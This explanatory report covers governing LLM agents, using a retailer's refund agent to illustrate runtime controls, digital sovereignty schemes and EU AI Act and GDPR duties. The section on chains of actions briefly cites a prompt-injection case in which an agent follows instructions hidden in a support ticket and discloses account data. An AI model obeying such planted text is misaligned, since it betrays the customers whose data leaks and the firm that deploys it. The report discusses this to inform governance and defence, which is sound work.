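# Governing LLM agents: digital sovereignty, environmental cost and regulatory compliance

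## What is an LLM agent system, and what does it mean to govern one?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plans steps, calls other programs and acts towards a goal with limited human involvement. If a customer complains about a broken kettle, a chatbot can write a reply, while an agent can also look up the order, issue a refund and close the case. An agentic system consists of one or more agents together with their tools, memory and controls.

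Definitions of an agent vary. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) maps the features that different bodies attribute to agents onto the OECD's own definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act does not define an agent, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out, although agents meet its broader definition of an AI system. In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

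Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, who checks it and who is responsible for the results. Proposals for doing this range from statutes to software. They also address different concerns: who controls the data and machines an agent relies on, how much energy it uses, whether it complies with the law, and whether it behaves well where the law does not specify what it should do.

### One refund, step by step

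Customer service is a convenient example because companies already sell agents for it. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) advertised an agent that looks up an order, processes a refund and updates the customer's record without human intervention. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three additions to Amazon's customer-service agents on November 30, 2026.

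Suppose a European online retailer runs an agent that may refund up to €100 on its own. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists eight parts of an agent, and a single refund uses all of them: model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, protocols, controls and logs.

A customer writes that an €80 kettle arrived cracked. The retailer's software sends the model that message, along with standing instructions (follow the returns policy, never refund more than the customer paid) and any record of earlier conversations in memory. The model produces a plan to find the order, check the policy and settle the claim.

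A model only produces text, so it cannot open the order database itself. Instead, it writes a request, in a set format, to use a tool that can. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. A protocol defines the format of these exchanges. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation.

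The model may have seen thousands of returns policies in training, but next it needs this retailer's current one. The software supplies it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches documents the retailer has chosen, picks out the passages closest to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. RAG is only as good as the search and the documents, so if the search returns last year's policy, the agent will apply it.

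The model then requests an €80 payment. Before the payment goes through, one control confirms that the agent has permission to use the payment tool. Another compares the amount with the €100 limit and would hold a larger refund until a clerk approved it. This refund is under the limit, so it is paid without a clerk's approval. The agent then updates the customer's record and sends an email. The system logs each request and result so that someone can reconstruct the case later.

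### What an agent can do, and how much it decides

Two properties of the refund agent are easy to run together. Its action range (IMDA's term is "action-space") is the set of things its tools and permissions make possible. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose among them, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The refund agent could have either one without much of the other:

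| | Can only read orders | Can read orders and pay refunds |
|---|---|---|
| **Little autonomy** | Looks up an order when a clerk asks | Prepares a refund, which a clerk releases |
| **Much autonomy** | Investigates a complaint its own way and writes a recommendation | Settles the complaint alone |

Researchers who test agents also use the distinction between the columns. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that τ-bench, a widely used test with simulated customers, separates tools that query a database from tools that change it, such as those that process refunds.

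Amazon's products show that agents can take much the same actions with very different degrees of autonomy. On the day it announced the self-service agent, the company also announced one that works beside a human representative. In AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025), that agent pulls the order history, calculates the refund and starts the return while the representative deals with the customer. An arrangement between these two followed a year later, described by 최 (2026) in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* for the Korean outlet iNews24. There the agent decides when to start a refund and fills in the order number and reason, but it cannot skip or rearrange the steps the company has set for the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment. Such hybrids are common, and AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) also promotes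 combining fixed rules with agent choice.

Range and autonomy contribute to risk differently. IMDA treats the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as factors in how bad a failure would be, and autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. The two also call for different remedies. A retailer can narrow an agent's range by taking a tool away. If the retailer only instructs the agent to avoid the tool, the agent may still call it, which is why IMDA prefers access controls to instructions wherever either would work.

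### Why a chain of actions is harder to govern than one answer

A person can check a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent takes a sequence of actions, which can break a rule even when no single action does. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) includes an example from customer service. An attacker hides instructions in a support ticket, and the agent reads the ticket and follows them, disclosing account data. Reading tickets and answering questions about accounts are both part of the agent's job, so the violation lies in the order of events.

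The retailer also cannot rely solely on testing the sequence in advance, because the model picks each step as it goes. The same complaint can lead to different paths on different days, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths that run from a handful of steps to thousands. Checking the result is not enough either. τ-bench notes that an agent may process the right return and still break policy because it never asked the customer to confirm. *CXBench* (2026), a newer test for regulated customer service, therefore scores the process separately from the outcome. An early error can also cause later ones. If the agent misreads the delivery date at the second step, it may wrongly refuse the refund at the fourth and tell the customer so at the fifth.

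An agent system also involves more parties. In the €80 refund, they are the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, the firm that built the agent, the payment company, the retailer and the customer. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, EU law regulates the model and the system around it separately, and different firms may owe the duties for each. If the retailer runs several agents, they can also conflict. IMDA imagines a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them.

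Each party can also receive data. The customer's name, address and purchases pass from the order database to the model's host, and from there into the logs, the payment system and the email service. Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French computer science institute, warns that agents can add recipients the customer never agreed to, and that data becomes hard to delete once several components hold copies.

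The chain also takes more computation. A chatbot would have answered the complaint with one run of the model, but the refund needed a new run after each tool returned its result, and each run processed a longer text. Inria notes that an agent, unlike a chatbot giving a single answer, can also get stuck in a loop, repeating the same steps and using electricity without getting closer to a result.

All this would matter less if a person checked every step, but people do so less often on longer tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls had a human somewhere in the loop and only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but these figures are a poor guide to refunds because nearly half the calls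 came from software engineering and only a few percent from customer service. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the refund agent sends every time it closes a case. People can also start to approve requests by reflex. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

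### Sovereignty, energy, law and ethics

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to control the data, technology and services it depends on. The retailer has little of it if a foreign supplier can stop its agent working by withdrawing the model. Even if the retailer keeps customer data on servers in Europe, a foreign government may still have legal power over the company that runs the servers.

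An agent uses electricity each time it runs its model, and the resulting emissions depend on how much it uses and how cleanly the local grid produces it. Many companies do not know how much electricity their AI uses. Of 30 that Inria consulted, 83% were interested in AI's energy impact, but only 47% had a way to measure it.

An agent's legal obligations depend on what it does and whom it affects. For a customer-service agent, Nannini and colleagues list the AI Act's transparency duties and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the retailer also let the agent decide who may buy on credit, it could fall into the AI Act's high-risk category, which carries far stricter duties.

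Ethics covers conduct that the law and the retailer's instructions leave open. Without breaking any rule, an agent might refund customers who threaten bad reviews sooner than those who ask politely. It is harder to settle whether that is wrong, and who should decide, than to check whether a refund exceeded €100.

### Five kinds of governance proposal

Binding law has the most force because it can impose fines and give injured customers a claim, whether or not a company agreed to the rules. But it binds people and companies rather than agents, and it is usually enforced after the event. For example, PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from January 1, 2027, a California rule will require a business to try to connect a customer stuck with an automated service to a person within 15 minutes of the customer asking, or to call back. The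 rule gives the business a reason to build an agent that hands over promptly, but it cannot make the agent do so in a particular case.

Technical standards turn broad duties into methods that an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies adopt such standards by choice unless a law or contract requires them, but even a voluntary standard can carry legal weight. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. In early 2026 most of these European standards were still working drafts, according to Nannini and colleagues. Standards specifically for agents are newer still. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards institute NIST began an initiative in February 2026 that covers agents' identity, authorisation,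 monitoring and interoperability.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that ISO's AI standards and NIST's risk framework describe how to manage an organisation but leave open which actions software should block. A company may therefore follow a standard faithfully and still run an agent without effective controls on its actions. Koch relied on public summaries of the ISO documents, so the argument applies to their general design, not to every clause. Koch proposes rewriting each goal as a record of who acts, what they do, what they act on, what condition applies, what decision follows, what evidence is kept and who is responsible. For the retailer, "authorise payments properly" might become a rule that the agent may send a refund through the payment system if the amount is €100 or less, and that a clerk decides otherwise. The log would keep the decision,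 and the head of customer service would be responsible for it.

A procurement scorecard lets a buyer grade what suppliers offer. The European Commission's Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels, for instance, grade cloud services from 0 to 4. A large public buyer can require a minimum grade for a contract, and suppliers may redesign their services to reach it. Suppliers that don't want the contract can ignore the scorecard. A small retailer has no comparable power over the company that sells it a model.

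Voluntary guides are not binding, but their issuers can revise them quickly. IMDA revised its framework with feedback from more than 60 companies, and can revise it again without a vote in parliament. A guide becomes binding only when someone else makes it so, as when a customer writes it into a contract.

Unlike the other four, software that checks an agent while it runs can stop a particular payment before it is sent. The simplest checks are fixed rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the retailer's case, the trigger would be a refund request, the condition an amount over €100, and the response a pause until a clerk approves.

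Where a rule needs interpretation, some designs use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the proposed action and a set of criteria and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers first used such judges to grade chatbots' answers. *COMPASS* (2026), a research prototype, pairs a judge with RAG to give it relevant documents when it assesses an action before the agent carries it out. A judge can cope with wording that no fixed rule covers, but it can also misread a case, as any language model can, and each verdict requires another model run.

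Kaptein and colleagues want the check to cover the whole path. Instructions to the model make a violation less likely but cannot prevent one. Access controls can remove email altogether, but if they allow it they cannot tell a harmless message from one that follows a look at confidential files. A content filter can spot an identity number in the text and still miss where the agent has been. Their alternative is a function:

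*p* = *f*(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

Here *p* is the probability that the next action would violate a policy. For an email to a customer, *p* might be low if the agent has opened only that customer's order, and high if it has just opened someone else's. The paper reports no experimental results, and someone still has to work out the probabilities.

A runtime check cannot enforce every requirement, however good the software is. Koch gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. Software can enforce "only approved vendors" and "a person must approve purchases above €5,000", because the rules are exact and the facts are available before the purchase. It cannot safely enforce "rank suppliers fairly", which Koch leaves to careful design, audits and human review. The company that installs a runtime check can also change it. The retailer, for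 example, can raise the €100 limit or switch the check off unless a law or a contract prevents it.

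## What does digital sovereignty require of an agent?

Digital sovereignty covers four matters: where data is stored, whose laws apply to it, who controls the model and the infrastructure, and whether someone else can withdraw access. A company can have one kind of control without the others. A retailer that rents servers in Frankfurt from an American company controls only where its data is stored. If it ran a downloaded American model on its own machines in Germany, nobody abroad could switch the model off, but the retailer would still rely on an American developer for improvements.

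Data residency, the requirement to store or process data in a given place, is the easiest of these to write into a contract and check. It also covers the least, as the path of a single refund shows.

### Following the refund across borders

Suppose a Belgian retailer runs its refund agent on an American company's model, which an American cloud company hosts in Frankfurt. The retailer has bought its other services separately. EU law applies throughout because the retailer is in the EU, but US law may apply as well:

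| Part of the refund | Where the data sits | Can US law reach it? | Who could cut off the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: complaint, order details, instructions | Frankfurt | Yes, through the cloud company | The model's developer or the cloud company |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Paris, with a French host | Probably not, if the host has no US business | The French host |
| Call to the payment tool | Amsterdam, with a Dutch payment company | Probably not, on the same condition | The payment company |
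| Call to the email tool | Virginia, with an American email company | Yes | The email company |
| Logs | Ohio, with an American monitoring company | Yes | The monitoring company |

The rows are connected because each tool's result is added to the prompt. By the time the agent requests the payment, the prompt may contain the complaint, the customer's address and a passage from memory. The French host no longer protects that passage once the software copies it to Frankfurt. Logging then creates another copy in Ohio.

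The prompt may also be stored after the refund is made. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required customer data for that model to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A retailer that wants to know where its customers' complaints are stored therefore has to ask the model's developer as well as the cloud company.

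The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A company may transfer data if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately, if a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses is in place, or if one of a few narrow exceptions applies. The Commission's finding for the United States covers only businesses that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy commitments. The retailer can lawfully send its logs to Ohio if the monitoring company has joined or if a valid safeguard is in place.

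If a cloud company stores data in Frankfurt but its Irish subsidiary lets engineers at its American parent access the data from Seattle, European regulators treat that access as a transfer.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid warrant or order, wherever the data is stored. Article 48 of the GDPR allows a foreign authority's demand for personal data to be recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the provider may have another lawful ground for the transfer. If a European retailer's agent stores a customer's complaint with one of these providers, the provider can therefore receive a US order that EU law forbids it to obey. The provider can contest the order in court, but the retailer may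 never hear about it, because a US court can forbid the provider to tell the retailer.

Nobody knows how often foreign governments seek ordinary businesses' data from their suppliers. The Government of Canada's November 2025 framework paper, *Digital Sovereignty*, found no documented case involving Canadian enterprises. It adds that such requests can require a judge's approval and must concern identified people or entities. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that requests are rare, because secrecy orders can keep them from becoming public. Still, few investigators would probably want a routine business file, such as one about a cracked kettle, though they may well want a ministry's correspondence or a hospital's records.

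If a retailer encrypts its stored data and holds the only key, its host can hand over only unreadable files. But a model has to read its prompt, so the text is normally exposed on the host's machines while the model runs. Techniques for shielding data during processing exist, and the Government of Canada plans to explore them. Until a retailer adopts one, the part of its agent that gathers the most personal data is the hardest to encrypt.

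### When someone withdraws the model

Sovereignty also concerns whether the agent keeps working. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. The order cited national security without giving details. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, Anthropic could not identify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

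Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access after the government relaxed the controls at the end of June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, had stayed available. A retailer whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 could have switched to one of them within the day if it had already tested the agent on a second model. A European data centre would not have helped, because the order restricted who could use the model, regardless of where they or their data were.

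A government can also restrict the use of chips abroad, so a developer can lose computing power that it rents in a third country. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, companies need licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using American chips in other countries without importing them. The rule does not target European retailers, but they also often rent computing that runs on American chips.

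A model with downloadable weights, the numbers produced by training that the software needs to run it, gives the strongest protection against withdrawal. No supplier can remotely recall files on the retailer's own disconnected servers. The retailer then has to maintain the model or pay a host to do so, and may have to accept a weaker model, though that may be good enough for refunds under €100. The retailer also needs to test any replacement before an emergency, because two models can produce different decisions from the same returns policy.

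### How the European Commission grades a cloud service

A buyer that cares about all this needs some way to compare suppliers. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which it wrote for a cloud tender, divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a weight in an overall score:

| Objective | Weight | Examples of what the buyer examines |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who owns, finances and directs the provider |
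| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys, and who develops and hosts the AI models |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run the service, and whether customers can leave it |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and open-source code |
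| Security and compliance | 10% | Security certificates, and EU control of monitoring |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy efficiency, disclosure of emissions, low-carbon power |

The low weight for law looks odd, given the CLOUD Act. The Commission attributes it to the significant safeguards on law and security already in the tender.

To calculate the score, the buyer divides the points a provider earned on each objective by the maximum available, multiplies by the weight and adds up the results:

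Sovereignty score = Σ (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

A provider with half the points on supply chain thus gets 10 of a possible 20.

Alongside the score, the buyer assigns each objective a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL. At SEAL-0, parties outside the EU have exclusive control and their own law governs the service. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends materially on non-EU suppliers. At SEAL-3, those suppliers have only marginal control. SEAL-4 requires complete EU control with no critical foreign dependency.

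Under the June 2026 implementation guidance for the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a service's overall SEAL grade is the lowest it receives on any objective. The buyer chooses a minimum SEAL, rejects every offer below it, and uses the score to compare the rest.

Suppose the minimum is SEAL-2. One provider earns full marks on seven objectives, but on law it earns only a fifth of the points and reaches only SEAL-1. It scores 92, but the buyer has to reject it because it misses the minimum on law. A second provider reaches SEAL-2 and earns 60% of the points on every objective, so it scores 60 and stays in the competition. The minimum therefore prevents a provider from offsetting legal exposure with strengths elsewhere, such as excellent open-source software.

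The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) reports 48 criteria for the assessment, but the Commission's guidance lists 43 questions in the version used for the tender. Evaluators ask 19 of those questions again for each technical layer of the service, to find dependencies that a single answer for the whole company would miss.

The most important requirement for an agent may be "EU design AI", which the guidance lists under data and AI for SEAL-3. Taken literally, this requirement prevents an agent service built on an American model from rising above SEAL-2 on that objective, and therefore overall. Among services that meet the minimum, however, the model has little effect on the score, even though it makes the refund agent's decisions. Control over AI models and data pipelines is one of four factors in an objective worth 10% of the score.

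### Who won the €180 million tender

The Commission first used the framework to buy cloud services for the EU's own institutions. *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (European Commission, 2025) announced a tender worth €180 million over six years, with room for up to four providers. The Commission later described the tender's entry requirement as SEAL-2.

In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) named four winners. Three reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom with OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a group led by Belgium's Proximus, reached SEAL-2. The group includes the French AI developer Mistral and uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the defence company Thales and Google Cloud. European companies operate the S3NS service, but the technology comes from Google.

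The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the Proximus award as a signal that foreign technology can qualify as sovereign if governance is strict enough, and the Commission drew the same conclusion. But according to the guidance, if a dispute cut a SEAL-2 provider off from the underlying technology, its service would continue without updates or security patches. An agent that can pay refunds would be dangerous to run for long without security patches, so SEAL-2 gives a customer little more than time to move elsewhere.

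A SEAL-3 provider could probably keep its present machines running through an embargo, but it would have trouble replacing them because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. The European Commission gave this dependence as the reason SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" in its guidance. Some weeks earlier, when it announced the awards, it had described SEAL-3 services as immune from supply-chain disruption by non-EU parties.

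Evaluators also had to rely on bidders' declarations about themselves. Checking these took considerable effort, according to the Commission, and would be harder for a city council with two procurement officers.

### The proposed EU law

The EU has not yet adopted a law that sets common sovereignty levels for cloud services, and the AI Act does not cover sovereignty, as the European Commission notes in the explanatory memorandum to its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026). CADA dates from June 3, 2026, and was still a proposal on November 18, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The European Parliament had presented a report on it a week earlier, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Adoption is unlikely before 2027, according to Mondaq's analysis.

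The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) would require public bodies to assess their sovereignty risks before buying cloud services and to choose one of four "Union assurance levels", whose criteria are in the annex. These levels do not correspond to the SEAL grades with the same numbers.

Level 1 requires the provider to be legally established in the EU and to keep its infrastructure there. Customer data must also stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. This data includes metadata and telemetry (records a service collects about its own use), and agents generate a lot of both. Level 2 allows foreign ownership only if the provider can show that neither its owner nor its owner's government can read customer data or disrupt the service. Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled providers, except those from countries that the Commission has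 recognised as meeting certain conditions. Level 4 excludes them all.

According to Mondaq, the Commission's working assumptions are that about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would need only Level 1, about a fifth Level 2 and about 1% Level 4. Large American cloud companies could therefore still compete for most of the market, though at Level 2 they would have to separate their European operations significantly from American control. An American company could not provide Level 3 services alone, because the CLOUD Act applies to it however it arranges its servers.

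The Belgian retailer would have no duties under these rules, since they apply to public buyers. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), businesses classed as essential entities under EU cybersecurity law could carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could later make these assessments compulsory in some sectors. A private retailer is more likely to benefit indirectly, if public contracts lead more providers to offer services that meet the higher levels.

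### Canada's approach

The Government of Canada has a more modest aim. It defines digital sovereignty as its ability to act autonomously over its digital infrastructure, data and intellectual property, and considers complete sovereignty impossible in an interconnected world. Its paper guides departments on where to look for dependence and how to reduce it in proportion to each system's importance. It has no levels or scores and adds no new requirements.

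The paper is blunter about data residency than much of the European debate. Storing data in Canada, or buying from a Canadian supplier, does not guarantee that the data is out of reach of foreign courts. The government keeps full legal control only if it delivers a service itself or uses providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. The paper also treats "deplatforming", in which a supplier cuts off a customer, as a risk to plan for through contracts and recovery exercises. Such planning would have helped a company that relied on Fable 5 in June more than a residency clause would have.

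The paper separates sovereignty from policies that favour domestic suppliers, but the government pursues both. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, describes a procurement process for a sovereign cloud that gives priority to providers under Canadian ownership and control. It also describes plans for a Canadian AI platform for use across government. Canada also has a national standard on digital sovereignty, which is closer to the European scorecard. Lexpert's *DGSI expands guidance for emerging technologies in revised national standard* reports that the standard's second edition adds an assessment framework and more guidance on AI.

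### Arguments for and against sovereignty requirements

The first argument for requirements is that there are so few suppliers. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there. Large public buyers acting together might create enough demand for someone to build an alternative, which no single retailer could do. The events of June 2026 strengthened this argument considerably, because customers lost access for more than two weeks and sceptics could no longer call the risk hypothetical.

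Cost is an obvious objection. Under CADA's Level 2, a foreign-owned provider would have to pay for staff and infrastructure in the EU, audits of foreign source code, and a plan for replacing any supplier of security-relevant software that fails or becomes subject to restrictions. Customers would eventually pay much of this cost. Europe is also short of data centres, and the Commission aims to triple capacity within five to seven years, so cheap European alternatives will probably not arrive soon. The Commission's €180 million tender is not a measure of the extra cost, because it mostly buys computing that the institutions would have needed anyway.

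Sovereign services may also be worse. Shared Services Canada describes a range from government-owned data centres, with the most sovereignty, to public clouds, with less control and more room to grow. The Commission praised the technical quality of its four winners and said European providers were closing the gap, which implies that a gap remains. An agent that uses a weaker model may misread more complaints and wrongly refuse more refunds. A retailer could reasonably decide that frequent small errors would harm its customers more than a remote chance of a foreign warrant.

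Foreign companies see the European rules as protectionist. Peters (2026) makes this argument in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body with an obvious interest in the outcome. Parts of the rules do support the charge. CADA would have public buyers consider "Union added value", which would count for no more than 15 of 120 points in a tender, according to Mondaq. The Cloud Sovereignty Framework also gives credit for jobs and investment in the EU. These criteria have little to do with whether a foreign government can read a customer's data or stop an agent. Ownership does affect that, so a rule about control can hurt American companies even if it wasn't designed to.

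Other critics think the requirements are too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report for the digital policy group Open Future, argues that CADA is more likely to preserve the present market than to change it. Level 2 still allows "sovereign cloud" arrangements with large American companies, and the criteria leave out hardware. The report also warns that the levels could become a ceiling, because a public body could not easily demand a higher level for work unrelated to public order.

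A provider could therefore earn a high CADA level while depending entirely on foreign chips. The Commission's procurement framework is better on this point because it examines hardware and gives supply chains the largest weight. But a buyer who sees only the final grade would still not know where the provider is dependent. The answers to the individual questions would be more useful to a retailer than the grade.

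### What a cloud grade leaves out about an agent's tools

If the Belgian retailer moved its agent to a SEAL-3 cloud and replaced the American model with a European one, the agent would still send its emails through Virginia and its logs to Ohio. The cloud would keep its grade, because the email and logging services are part of the retailer's system, not the cloud provider's.

Both European schemes cover only the cloud provider and the companies that help it deliver its service. Under the European Commission's guidance, evaluators follow the provider's whole chain of subcontractors and suppliers. CADA's European Commission annex counts only subcontractors that contract directly with the provider. The email company's contract is with the retailer, so neither scheme covers it.

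With ordinary software, a programmer usually decides in advance which fields it will send to outside services, but an agent writes its own requests. If the retailer gives the agent a web search tool to check whether a kettle has a known fault, it might search for the kettle's model number, or it might paste in the whole complaint with the customer's name. Only the second search sends personal data abroad, although both use the same cloud, model and tool.

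The service that receives an agent's data may also use it. From Level 2 upwards, CADA would forbid training AI systems operated by foreign companies on data generated by using the cloud service. Irion and Warso point out that the ban does not explicitly cover all customer data. An agent's logs would probably count as generated data, but the complaint the customer typed might not. The ban covers only the cloud service, so the retailer would need a separate promise from the search company.

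Agents appear in CADA's annex, but as a technology for Europe to develop. One of its eight "grand challenges" for research is a European platform for running large numbers of them securely. In the meantime, a retailer has to assess each tool as carefully as the cloud, with the same four questions: where its data goes, whose law applies, who runs it and who can cut it off. The retailer can also limit the agent to an approved list of services and remove names and addresses before a request leaves. Prototypes such as COMPASS try to judge the sovereignty of each action as it happens, but sending less data is simpler. For example, the payment company needs the order number and amount, but not the complaint.

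## Which laws apply to an agent, and can an agent comply with them?

EU law has no separate category for LLM agents, so a retailer must work out its duties from what its agent does: whose data it reads, what it can change and whom its decisions affect. For an agent that pays small refunds, the EU AI Act requires little more than telling customers they are dealing with AI. If the retailer used much the same software to sort job applications, it would face the Act's strictest duties, though not until December 2027.

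### How the AI Act covers agents

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. LLM agents that use tools, such as one that reads a complaint and pays a refund, clearly meet this definition. The European Commission's guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, concludes that this definition and the one for general-purpose models are enough to cover agents. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was a little less definite in April 2026, saying the rules cover agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026). Her early remarks prompted questions about whether every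 agent counts as an AI system, according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

Separate rules apply to the model inside the agent. The provider of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation to companies that build on it, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, and according to its guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents.

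A retailer that rents the model has none of these model duties. Its duties depend on whether it is a deployer, a provider or both. A deployer uses an AI system professionally, while a provider develops one and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer is a deployer if it buys a finished refund agent, and both a deployer and a provider if its programmers build the agent on a rented model.

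A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Under Commission guidelines, which do not bind courts, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the *model* only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, far more than an ordinary retailer will use.

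### A refund agent and a recruitment agent

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, the third covers uses that require transparency, and the lowest covers everything else.

The refund agent belongs in the third group. Its provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties in July 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. One of the bans could also apply if the agent exploited vulnerable customers' confusion until they dropped valid claims, but only if this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

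Suppose the retailer also gives the model access to job applications, so that it can rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejections. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas, includes recruitment. The agent's provider must manage risks throughout the agent's life, check its data for bias, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the agent, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act (usually without an outside assessor) and register it in an EU database.

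The retailer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and inform applicants and staff. Some deployers, such as public bodies and banks that score credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the agent. The Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until January 15, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

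A recruitment agent may fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. But a recruitment agent that profiles applicants is always high-risk, and ranking applicants seems to require profiling them.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because the company selling one cannot know whether a customer will use it to sort CVs. Nannini and colleagues advise the seller either to exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or to build the assistant to meet the requirements of the strictest risk class it can foresee. Excluding those uses only in the contract may not protect the customer. If a manager uses an office assistant to sort CVs when its terms forbid this, the employer has arguably changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have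 to produce technical documentation for software it did not write.

### What the GDPR says about automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to both agents. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

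A wrongly refused €80 refund probably falls below the threshold, though a customer could argue that it affects a legal right. Rejecting a job applicant much more clearly meets the threshold, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

Article 22 may still apply if the retailer adds a person to review the result at the end. Regulators expect that reviewer to have the authority and information to change it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of job applicants may be an automated decision if a recruiter almost always rejects those ranked lowest.

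### When the AI Act's duties begin
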